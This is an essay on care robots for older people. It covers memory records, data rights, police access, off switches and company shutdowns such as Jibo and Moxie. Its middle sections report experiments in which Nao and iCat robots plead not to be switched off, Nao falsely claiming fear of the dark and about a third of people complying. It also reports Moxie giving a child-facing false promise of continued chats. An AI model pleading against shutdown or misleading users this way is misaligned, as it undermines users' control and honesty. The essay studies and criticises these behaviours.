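Anyone who can edit a care robot's records has considerable power over its user. Wang and colleagues mention domestic abuse, in which a partner might alter the records to control or harm the user. A relative could also cause harm by accidentally entering his own medicine under the user's name. The robot should therefore record who changed what, and show the user any change to their medicines before acting on it.

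The robot should also look for evidence outside its memory, such as whether Joan's tablet is still in its box. If the box is empty and they still disagree, it should consider whether a missed dose or a double dose would be worse. If the medicine is dangerous to take twice, it should advise her to wait and offer to ring the pharmacist. It should not insist it is right just because its record is more precise than her memory.

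A related question is whether a robot should keep learning about someone who is losing mental capacity. In *Acts of Configuration*, Sim, Foong and colleagues (2026) discussed this with 15 people in Singapore, aged 40 and over, who had trained an AI program (not a robot) to convey their wishes about future medical care. Participants wanted the program to keep learning while they had capacity and to stay the same afterwards, when they could no longer correct it. One man said he wanted it not to make the right decision but "to make my decision".

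Keeping a person's earlier preferences fixed is a good rule for decisions about life support but a poor one for music. A woman who hated pop songs all her life may start to enjoy them after she develops dementia, and a robot that never updated its record of her tastes would keep playing her Brahms. The robot could keep her earlier instructions about medical treatment unchanged and still learn what she enjoys now.

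### MeBo and the right to correct a guess

MeBo is a voice program that encourages older people to talk about their lives and remembers what they tell it. It runs in a web browser, and its designers plan to give it a physical form. *MeBo Leaves a Piece of You Behind* (Rahman, Nasri and colleagues, 2026) describes designing it with 11 older people and then testing it with 20 others.

MeBo's memory is unusually open to inspection. A dashboard labels each entry "You said this" or "MeBo noticed", to separate what users told it from what it inferred. Users can correct or delete either kind, which changes what MeBo says later. If MeBo inferred that a man avoids talking about his brother, he could delete the inference without having to explain it.

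Users can let relatives see or edit their stored memories, and can withdraw that permission at any time. A relative with editing rights can add photographs and correct details. This could help, but it also lets a daughter change what MeBo tells her mother about her mother's own life. Rahman and colleagues leave open whose account MeBo should preserve when relatives remember an event differently. If the user has forgotten something that her family remembers and MeBo has stored, MeBo keeps both accounts and does not challenge her. This is kinder than correcting her, and getting a wedding date wrong does much less harm than getting the time of a medication dose wrong.

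The 20 participants, aged 66 to 78, each spent one 90-minute session with the researchers. They played a 65-year-old called Alex in eight linked scenes that simulated a year of use. The researchers had already filled MeBo's memory with invented details about Alex, and participants added memories of their own. They gave the program an average usability score of 87.75 out of 100. The tools for managing memories were among the highest-rated features, and one participant trusted MeBo "significantly more" because she could delete anything. Some participants had limits on what they would share. One woman did not want to involve her family because her daughters did not know about parts of her life.

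Participants' mood improved during the session, but their loneliness did not change significantly. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from an enjoyable conversation with the researchers. Participants' average score for intending to use MeBo was 3.92 out of 5, and seven of the 20 scored at or below the midpoint.

The test is better evidence that older people can use these controls than that they will. Much of the information MeBo stored was about Alex, whose secrets nobody had a reason to protect. After a year of using the robot at home, a real user might have hundreds of entries and little desire to check them. The version tested also relied on outside companies' models, including Google's Gemini for conversation, so deleting an entry from the dashboard doesn't necessarily delete any data those companies keep.

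### Access and erasure in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over data that companies hold about them. Britain has kept a similar law. A user can ask the robot's maker for a copy of her data, and can ask why the company has it and who has received it. The company normally has a month to reply. She can also have mistakes corrected.

These rights very probably cover the robot's guesses about her as well as her own words. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data, and a robot's note such as "seems depressed since March" is a similar kind of comment.

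The right to erasure has more conditions. It applies, for example, when the company no longer needs the data, or when the user withdraws consent and the company has no other legal ground for processing the data. The company can keep data it needs to meet a legal duty or deal with a legal claim. It may therefore have to delete a woman's stories about her marriage but be allowed to keep the log of the day its robot dropped her.

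Models are harder to deal with. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which represents the EU's national regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. If people could realistically extract someone's data from it, the GDPR still applies. Regulators can order a company to delete a model it developed unlawfully, though one user's request is unlikely to lead to that.

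The GDPR does not cover purely personal or household activities, so it may not help a woman whose son reads her records on the family tablet. She would need controls in the robot.

American users have less protection. Some of the people Bell and colleagues interviewed expected HIPAA, the main federal health privacy law, to cover a home robot used for medical purposes. Sedenberg, Chuang and Mulligan (2016), in *Designing Commercial Therapeutic Robots for Privacy Preserving Systems and Ethical Research Practices*, explain that the law applies to health providers and insurers, and generally not to a robot that someone buys privately. They imagine a boy who uses a learning robot for three years because of a disability. A larger company later buys the robot's maker and, when he is 30, uses his old records to advertise developmental technology for his new baby.

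### After the owner dies

The GDPR does not cover dead people's data, although EU countries can make their own rules. France, for instance, lets people leave instructions about what should happen to their data after they die. Where there are no such rules, what happens to the data may depend on the company's terms and on who has the password.

The people who tried MeBo differed on what should happen to their conversations after they died. One man wanted to leave his stories to his daughter and granddaughter, but he called the raw conversations "the rough draft of me" and would polish them first. One woman did not want her family involved while she was alive, but liked the idea of sharing some of her thoughts after her death. Both wanted to choose what to leave, so a company that gave the whole archive to their next of kin would go against their wishes.

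Participants in Singapore thought a program that conveyed a person's medical wishes should end once it had done so. If it continued after the person's death, they thought it should have a different role, such as comforting the family, and one participant wanted that to be a separate product. Another warned that lifelike voices could make grief worse.

Little research has asked older people specifically about robots. Sweatman (2026) reports in *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI* that a doctoral student at the University of Calgary is running a study with older people on what should happen to a companion robot and its data when the owner dies. Until there are better answers, a cautious default would be to lock the robot's memory at death, give relatives only what the owner had marked for them, and delete the rest after a fixed period long enough to investigate a suspicious death.

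### Police, courts and the robot's records

Conversations with a companion robot lack the legal protection given to those with a lawyer or a priest, though they may feel just as private. In the United States, police generally need a warrant to search a home or to make a company hand over the contents of stored conversations. Police in Arkansas sought recordings from an Amazon Echo speaker after a man died in a friend's hot tub in 2015. Amazon resisted until the suspect agreed to release them, and prosecutors later dropped the case. In 2018 a judge in New Hampshire ordered Amazon to hand over recordings from the home where two women had been killed.

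English police can also obtain warrants and court orders for digital records. Since August 2026, authorities in one EU country have been able to order many online services in another to hand over data, normally within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. These rules would probably cover a company that stores a companion's memories for its users. In civil cases, too, a court can order someone to disclose records relevant to a claim.

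Courts should treat a care robot's records cautiously. A log showing that the robot reminded María to take her medicine at 4 pm doesn't prove that she heard the reminder, and an inferred mood is only a guess. If several relatives share an account, it may be unclear who gave an instruction.

Records can also protect the user. A recording might show that a carer hit her or that the robot ignored her when she told it to stop. Deleting everything quickly would spare her embarrassment but could protect an abuser. A sensible compromise is to delete ordinary conversation early and keep a brief safety log for longer, with a copy that no single person in the house can erase.

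### Wiping the memory of Frank's robot

If privacy were the only issue in *Robot & Frank*, the decision to wipe the robot's memory would be mostly Frank's. The memory holds his mornings, his walks and his confusion, and he could reasonably want all of it erased. But he wants to keep it, and the robot's efforts to keep him out of prison don't justify overriding that wish. His children and the librarian also appear in the recordings, so they have some interest in how the recordings are handled. That is a reason to restrict who sees the recordings, but not a reason to keep them.

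The burglaries change this, because the recordings are evidence of a wrong against other people. In New York, it is a crime to destroy evidence to keep it out of an expected official proceeding. Frank presses the switch as the police close in, just after the robot has told him why he should, so he may well commit a further offence. Routine nightly deletion would be different, at least until somebody had reason to expect an investigation. Frank's privacy would justify limiting the police to the recordings of the burglaries, but not destroying those recordings.

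Philosophers disagree on the separate question of whether anyone owes anything to the robot itself. Joanna Bryson argued in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) that robots are tools and that people should not build ones to which they have obligations. On this view, wiping the robot's memory does not wrong it. Kate Darling, a researcher on robots and law, has argued for protecting some social robots for people's sake, partly because cruelty to a lifelike machine might make people crueller to each other. David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh suggest that moral standing depends on how people relate to a being and not only on its inner properties, which would give Frank's friendship with the robot some moral weight.

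Jeff Sebo and Robert Long argue in *Moral Consideration for AI Systems by 2030* (2023) that people should give some moral weight to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious. Their view leaves it unclear whether losing its memory harms a robot that has no wish to keep it. Frank's robot asks him to erase its memory, but if it did have interests, this request would be weak evidence of what they were, because its makers built it to put Frank first.

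## Switching a robot off: experiments and company shutdowns

In *Robot & Frank*, Frank switches off the robot to destroy evidence, and his daughter Madison switches it off because she disapproves of robot carers. The robot's maker never intervenes in the film, but a company whose robots depend on its servers can shut them down in every home at once.

A user who switches off her own robot mostly affects herself, although her relatives may be relying on its alerts. When a relative switches it off, the user usually has more to lose than the relative does. When Madison switched off Frank's robot, he lost his cook and his main company. If a user has capacity and wants her robot on, her daughter has no more right to switch it off than to unplug the television, though a visitor can fairly ask for the microphone to be off while they talk. If the user cannot make the decision, carers should consider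 what she enjoys as well as whether the robot annoys them.

A company usually ends a robot's service because it wants to save money or has run out. Frank persuaded Madison to turn his robot back on, but when the company has shut down the servers a robot depends on, nobody in the user's house can restore it.

### An off switch the user can reach

An off switch protects autonomy because it works even when a person can't control the robot in other ways. A woman whose robot keeps suggesting exercises may not know how to change its settings, or her son may have locked them. With a switch, she can stop the robot herself without having to convince anyone that she has had enough.

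A resident can use an off switch only if she can find it. *Social robots in advanced dementia* describes PARO, the robotic seal, as having hard Velcro over the access to its mechanism, so that the mechanism is not easy to reach during therapy sessions. This presumably prevents accidents, and it makes the seal more convincing as an animal. But a resident with dementia may not know how to turn PARO off, and if she thinks it is alive, she won't look for a switch. Staff should therefore treat pushing PARO away or covering it up as a request to remove it.

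People without dementia can also struggle to switch a robot off. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), an experimenter showed participants how to shut down a small Nao robot by holding down a button. Of the 71 who later tried, 35 needed more than one attempt, and 11 needed help. Nearly all the participants were students, most of them on technical courses, and a user with arthritis and poor eyesight would need a button that is much easier to see and hold down.

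A single switch can also turn off functions the user wants to keep. If the same button silences the robot's chatter and disables its fall alarm, a woman who wants a quiet evening has to give up the alarm. Separate controls for speech, cameras and movement would solve most of this problem, as long as one obvious control still turns everything off.

### When a safety function may keep running

If someone presses the off button while a robot is lifting her out of bed, the robot must keep supporting her. It should stop safely, as the standards on emergency stops require, and lower her before it shuts down. In a block of flats, a smoke alarm may also stay on after she switches the robot off, because a fire would endanger the neighbours.

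Fall alerts are a harder case. Louis, the poker player in the European focus groups, doesn't want his robot to tell his family when he falls. If he has capacity, switching off the robot should also turn off the alerts. But his daughters-in-law might then assume from its silence that he is fine. It seems fair to tell them that the alerts are off, provided Louis knows they will be told. He would lose a little privacy, but the alerts would stay off as he decided.

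If a user lacks the capacity to make this decision, the people responsible for her care may keep an alarm on in her best interests. A pressure mat beside the bed would be less intrusive than a camera, because it can detect that she has got up but does not film her. The robot should show clearly what is still running, since most people would assume that a machine with a dark screen has stopped listening.

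### Hesitating at the switch

Experimenters have studied whether people find it hard to switch off a robot even when they can reach the switch. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007), participants played the code-breaking game Mastermind with iCat, a small robot with an expressive face. The robot gave either good or bad advice, and either asked politely to make a suggestion or insisted that it was its turn. Participants knew they would have to switch it off after the game, and this would erase its memory and personality forever. When they went to do so, the robot begged them not to, and its speech slowed as they turned the dial.

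All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off, but some took much longer than others. The table gives the average number of seconds from the instruction until they finished turning the dial.

| | Agreeable robot | Disagreeable robot |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice | 34.5 | 15.3 |
| Bad advice | 17.7 | 11.8 |

Each group had only eight or 11 people, and their times varied widely, so Bartneck and colleagues advise great care in interpreting the results. Some participants may simply have wanted to hear what the robot would say next. Because the robot begged in every version, the experiment can't show whether begging made a difference.

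Horstmann and colleagues tested whether a robot's social behavior and protests affect people's willingness to switch it off. Their 85 participants spent about ten minutes with a Nao robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The robot joked and talked about itself with some participants, once claiming to have eaten a pizza as big as it was, and kept to the task with the others. An experimenter then told participants over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. With 43 of them, the robot protested that it was scared it would not "brighten up again".

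Thirteen of those 43 people left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 whose robot kept quiet. The robot's earlier friendliness did not significantly affect this choice. Of the 14 who left it on, eight felt sorry for it and six did not want to act against its will. Among the other reasons given, three people said they had been free to choose, two wondered whether the robot would go on interacting with them, and two were afraid of doing something wrong.

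Among people who switched the robot off, those who had heard the plea from the businesslike robot hesitated longest, averaging 14.4 seconds, compared with 6.2 for those who had heard it from the friendly one. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that an emotional outburst was harder to make sense of from a robot that had shown no feelings before. A few very slow people may account for much of the gap. Still, a robot's plea can apparently affect a user even if the robot hasn't befriended her first.

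Leaving the robot on had no downside for these participants, and nobody had told them to turn it off. Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, made the choice harder by telling 106 students in Hungary beforehand to switch Nao off at the end of a task. When they were about to do it, the robot asked them not to and said it was afraid of the dark. Thirty-five students (33%) did not switch it off, close to the 30% in the German experiment. Students who had supervised the robot during the task gave in about as often as those who had worked with it as equals.

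This supports the earlier result but is not an exact replication. Őrsi and colleagues had no group with a silent robot, and some of the 35 may have been confused rather than persuaded, since people who weren't sure what to do could ask the experimenter. Students who felt more tension after the plea were more likely to leave the robot on, so a plea may work by making people uncomfortable as well as sympathetic.

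### Whether a care robot should plead to stay on

A care robot should never plead to be left on, because an off switch is meant to let the user stop the robot without having to argue with it. Nao's plea was also dishonest, because Nao isn't afraid of the dark. About a third of the students gave in after knowing the robot for only a few minutes. A widow who has talked to a care robot every day for two years might find it much harder to refuse, although these experiments did not test that.

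One could defend a robot's plea to stay on when it is good for the user. Suppose a forgetful man is about to switch off the robot that reminds him to take his heart pill. A frightened voice might stop him, but so might being told that he will get no reminder tonight. The robot can tell him this once and then obey. If he can't understand, his carers need to arrange another reminder, and frightening him would not help them do that.

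A robot can seem to suffer without saying anything. Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, asked 40 students to switch off an industrial robotic arm that had appeared to watch them sort screws for about two minutes. For half the students, the motors all cut out at once, as in a normal shutdown, and the arm collapsed. Seventeen of these 20 students described the shutdown in negative terms such as "dying" or "lifeless". For the other half, the arm slowly folded itself up before the motors stopped, and 17 of the 20 described it neutrally, for example as going to sleep.

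The slow fold is gentler on the user, but it also made the arm seem more alive: students rated its liveliness 3.09 out of 5 when it folded and 2.68 when it collapsed. They also found the folding arm more intelligent and likeable. Since people in the Mastermind experiment hesitated longest over a clever, agreeable robot, one that appears to fall asleep might become harder to switch off each night. Nobody seems to have tested this. An emergency stop should not wait for the robot to finish folding.

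### Jibo's goodbye without a date

When a company ends a service, its users don't control the shutdown. Jibo was a tabletop robot that wriggled as it talked and played music. In March 2019, 18 months after the first ones went on sale, Jibos told their owners goodbye because their servers were going to close. *Goodnight, Sweet Bot* reports that the company holding the rights to the technology had not named a date. Some owners had grown fond of their robots and could not know which conversation would be the last. In 2020 another company bought the technology, which made it even less clear whether Jibo was finished.

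In *Death of a Robot*, Carter, Reig and colleagues (2020) studied how people on Twitter mourned Jibo, another home robot called Kuri, and the Mars rover Opportunity. They removed identifying details from tweets and asked participants whether each was about a person, an animal, a robot or another object. Participants thought most of the tweets were about people. But mourners used "R.I.P." almost only for humans and animals, so they did not talk about robots in quite the same way. Tweets are also a poor measure of grief, and the people who mourned Opportunity had never lived with it.

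An uncertain ending may be especially hard to get over. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, analysed posts from five Reddit forums about AI companions. People who thought a change to their companion was reversible tended to get stuck trying to undo it. Those who ended the relationship themselves showed more closure, perhaps because they had already begun to lose interest. Even so, a firm closing date would have let Jibo's owners choose when to say goodbye.

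### Moxie's closure

The American company Embodied launched Moxie, a 15-inch robot for children aged five to ten, in 2020. Moxie cost $799 and relied on a language model running on remote servers. In December 2024 Embodied announced that it was closing. Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* reports that an investor had failed at the last minute to provide expected funding, and that Embodied thought the service would probably end within days. The servers ran until 30 January 2025, according to Aaron in the robotics newsletter *What Happens When Robots Die?*. Families who had hurried their goodbyes then waited weeks for the shutdown.

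Parents posted videos of crying children. In one video from CCCB Lab's *Technogrief*, a father tells his daughter that the company ran out of money and that she should play with Moxie as much as she can. Popular Science describes another in which an owner asks Moxie whether she should keep it on her shelf after the shutdown. Moxie replies that this would be nice because "we can keep chatting and have fun together". That was untrue, and a child could easily have taken it as a promise.

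In *Rip Moxie*, Jonas, Tanaka and Su (2026) analysed Embodied's public communications and users' online reactions. They found that the company had missed important chances to prepare people for the robot's last conversations. Without a planned ending, parents had to comfort their children, explain what was happening and deal with the technical problems themselves. Online reactions probably overrepresent the most upset families, but the company's failure to plan is visible in its own announcements.

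Some of Embodied's former engineers then produced OpenMoxie, free software that lets a family run a replacement server on a home computer. It preserves features such as reading activities and daily missions, and it saved some robots that would otherwise have stopped working. However, Embodied did not support OpenMoxie, and it works only on robots that received a particular update before the original servers closed. It was also little use to parents who had never set up a server.

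### Who should answer for a child's grief

In *I don't Want You to Die*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) showed 72 American adults a four-minute video of children reacting to the shutdown and asked who was responsible for the children's distress. Participants most often named the company, but many also named parents, developers, marketers or the government. Democrats tended to blame the company's failures and wanted public help or regulation, while Republicans put more weight on parents' duty to prevent overattachment. Parents were more interested in how to help a child through the loss, whereas people without children often questioned why anyone had bought the robot.

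They were almost evenly split on whether the service should have to continue, with many undecided. Supporters suggested a final update to keep basic functions going, or a $10 monthly subscription. Opponents asked who would pay the bills of a bankrupt company, and some thought the children were better off without Moxie.

The survey is better evidence of the range of opinion than of how common each view is. The sample was small, and Yang and colleagues had deliberately chosen clips of distressed children, which may have made participants more critical of the company. The researchers also did not survey the families who had lost a robot.

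### What carries over to older people

Moxie's users were children, and a shutdown could be either easier or harder for older adults. Most adults know that companies go bankrupt and don't need a parent to explain it. But a widow who got her robot after her husband died may feel she is losing a companion for the second time. If she lives alone, it could be days before anyone notices how upset she is. A person with dementia may keep asking why the robot won't answer, and her carers will have to explain each time.

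Older people may also depend on a robot for practical help. A child who loses Moxie loses a playmate and some lessons, while an older man whose robot stops working might lose his medicine reminders and fall alerts on the same day. There is little direct evidence on this. Berlinger and colleagues note that long-term datasets on older adults' use of AI tools do not yet exist.

Robots for older people carry the same risk as children's robots. Aldebaran, which made Nao and the Pepper robots used in the care-home trial, collapsed in 2025. Many older people also have a robot only on loan. An agency that lends out ElliQ robots could end the loan even if the manufacturer is doing well, and researchers normally take their robots back after a trial. These endings are at least predictable, so the lender can discuss them with the user before she accepts the robot.

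### Notice, offline functions and money in reserve

Advance notice is the simplest remedy. Users need a date, a list of what will stop working, and enough time to replace anything important. But a company in trouble has reasons to keep quiet, because an announcement could scare off the investor who might save it. Embodied said it had expected its funding to arrive. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act is due to require makers of connected products to inform users before closing down, as far as they can. This would not guarantee a long warning, so buyers should also learn, before they pay, which functions depend on the company's survival.

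Offline functions would protect users even if the company suddenly collapsed. In 2024, consumer groups asked the US Federal Trade Commission to make companies guarantee a minimum support period and ensure that their products still work without the internet. Popular Science doubts that offline operation is feasible for robots like Moxie, whose conversation runs on distant servers. Smaller language models can now run on home computers, but they need extra hardware and usually converse less well.

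Yang and colleagues suggest a layered design, with full functions online, fewer on the home network and a basic set offline. For care robots, the basic set should include medicine reminders, which need only a clock and a list of tablets rather than a language model, and a way to call for help that doesn't pass through the maker's servers. An abandoned robot with a camera will stop getting security updates, so its offline mode should disconnect everything except the emergency call.

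Data export lets a user keep something of the relationship by saving her stories, photographs and reminder schedule in a format other software can read. She could then have the company delete its copies. European law already gives people a right to take some of their data elsewhere, but Yang and colleagues consider the technology for doing so underdeveloped. Exported memories would help a new robot ask about the user's grandchildren, but wouldn't turn it into the old robot. A company that advertised them as a way to bring the old robot back would be misleading people who are grieving.

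The best argument for a reserve is that all of this costs money just when the company has run out. If servers cost $6 a month for each robot (an invented figure), six months of service would cost $36, or less than 5% of Moxie's price. The company could put this money into a separate trust when it sold the robot, so that creditors could not take it. Aaron proposes software escrow, in which a third party holds the program's code and releases it if the company fails. Escrow would have been useful to a school or a care home with technical staff, but someone would still have had to pay for the servers and run them. Large companies have fewer excuses, because they usually still have money when they drop a product. When Amazon ended support for the business version of its Astro robot in 2024, it promised to refund the $2,349.99 price and add a $300 credit.

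### Planned farewells

Jonas and colleagues propose a designed farewell that helps users detach from the robot, and Andriella and colleagues include support for attached users in their plan for retiring personalised robots. Poonsiriwong and colleagues sketch a chatbot companion with a built-in lifespan, so that its user knows from the beginning that it will end. A fixed lifespan might suit an app that teaches social skills for three months, but it would cause an unnecessary loss for an 85-year-old who wants company at breakfast.

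These are proposals, and researchers haven't yet shown that a planned farewell reduces grief. A bad one could increase it, especially if the robot acts as though it is dying. Oberlender and Erel mention that some robot companies already offer funeral services for robots they can't repair. An owner who asks for a funeral may well find it comforting, but a company shouldn't assume that every customer wants one.

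A care robot could tell its user plainly that the company is closing, when it will stop working and whom to call for help. It could offer to go through her saved stories with her, and let her choose to switch it off before the final day. It should not tell her that it is frightened, or that they will keep talking after it stops working. The agency that supplied the robot should also arrange for someone to visit her that week, check that she has another way to call for help after a fall, and ask whether she misses the robot.
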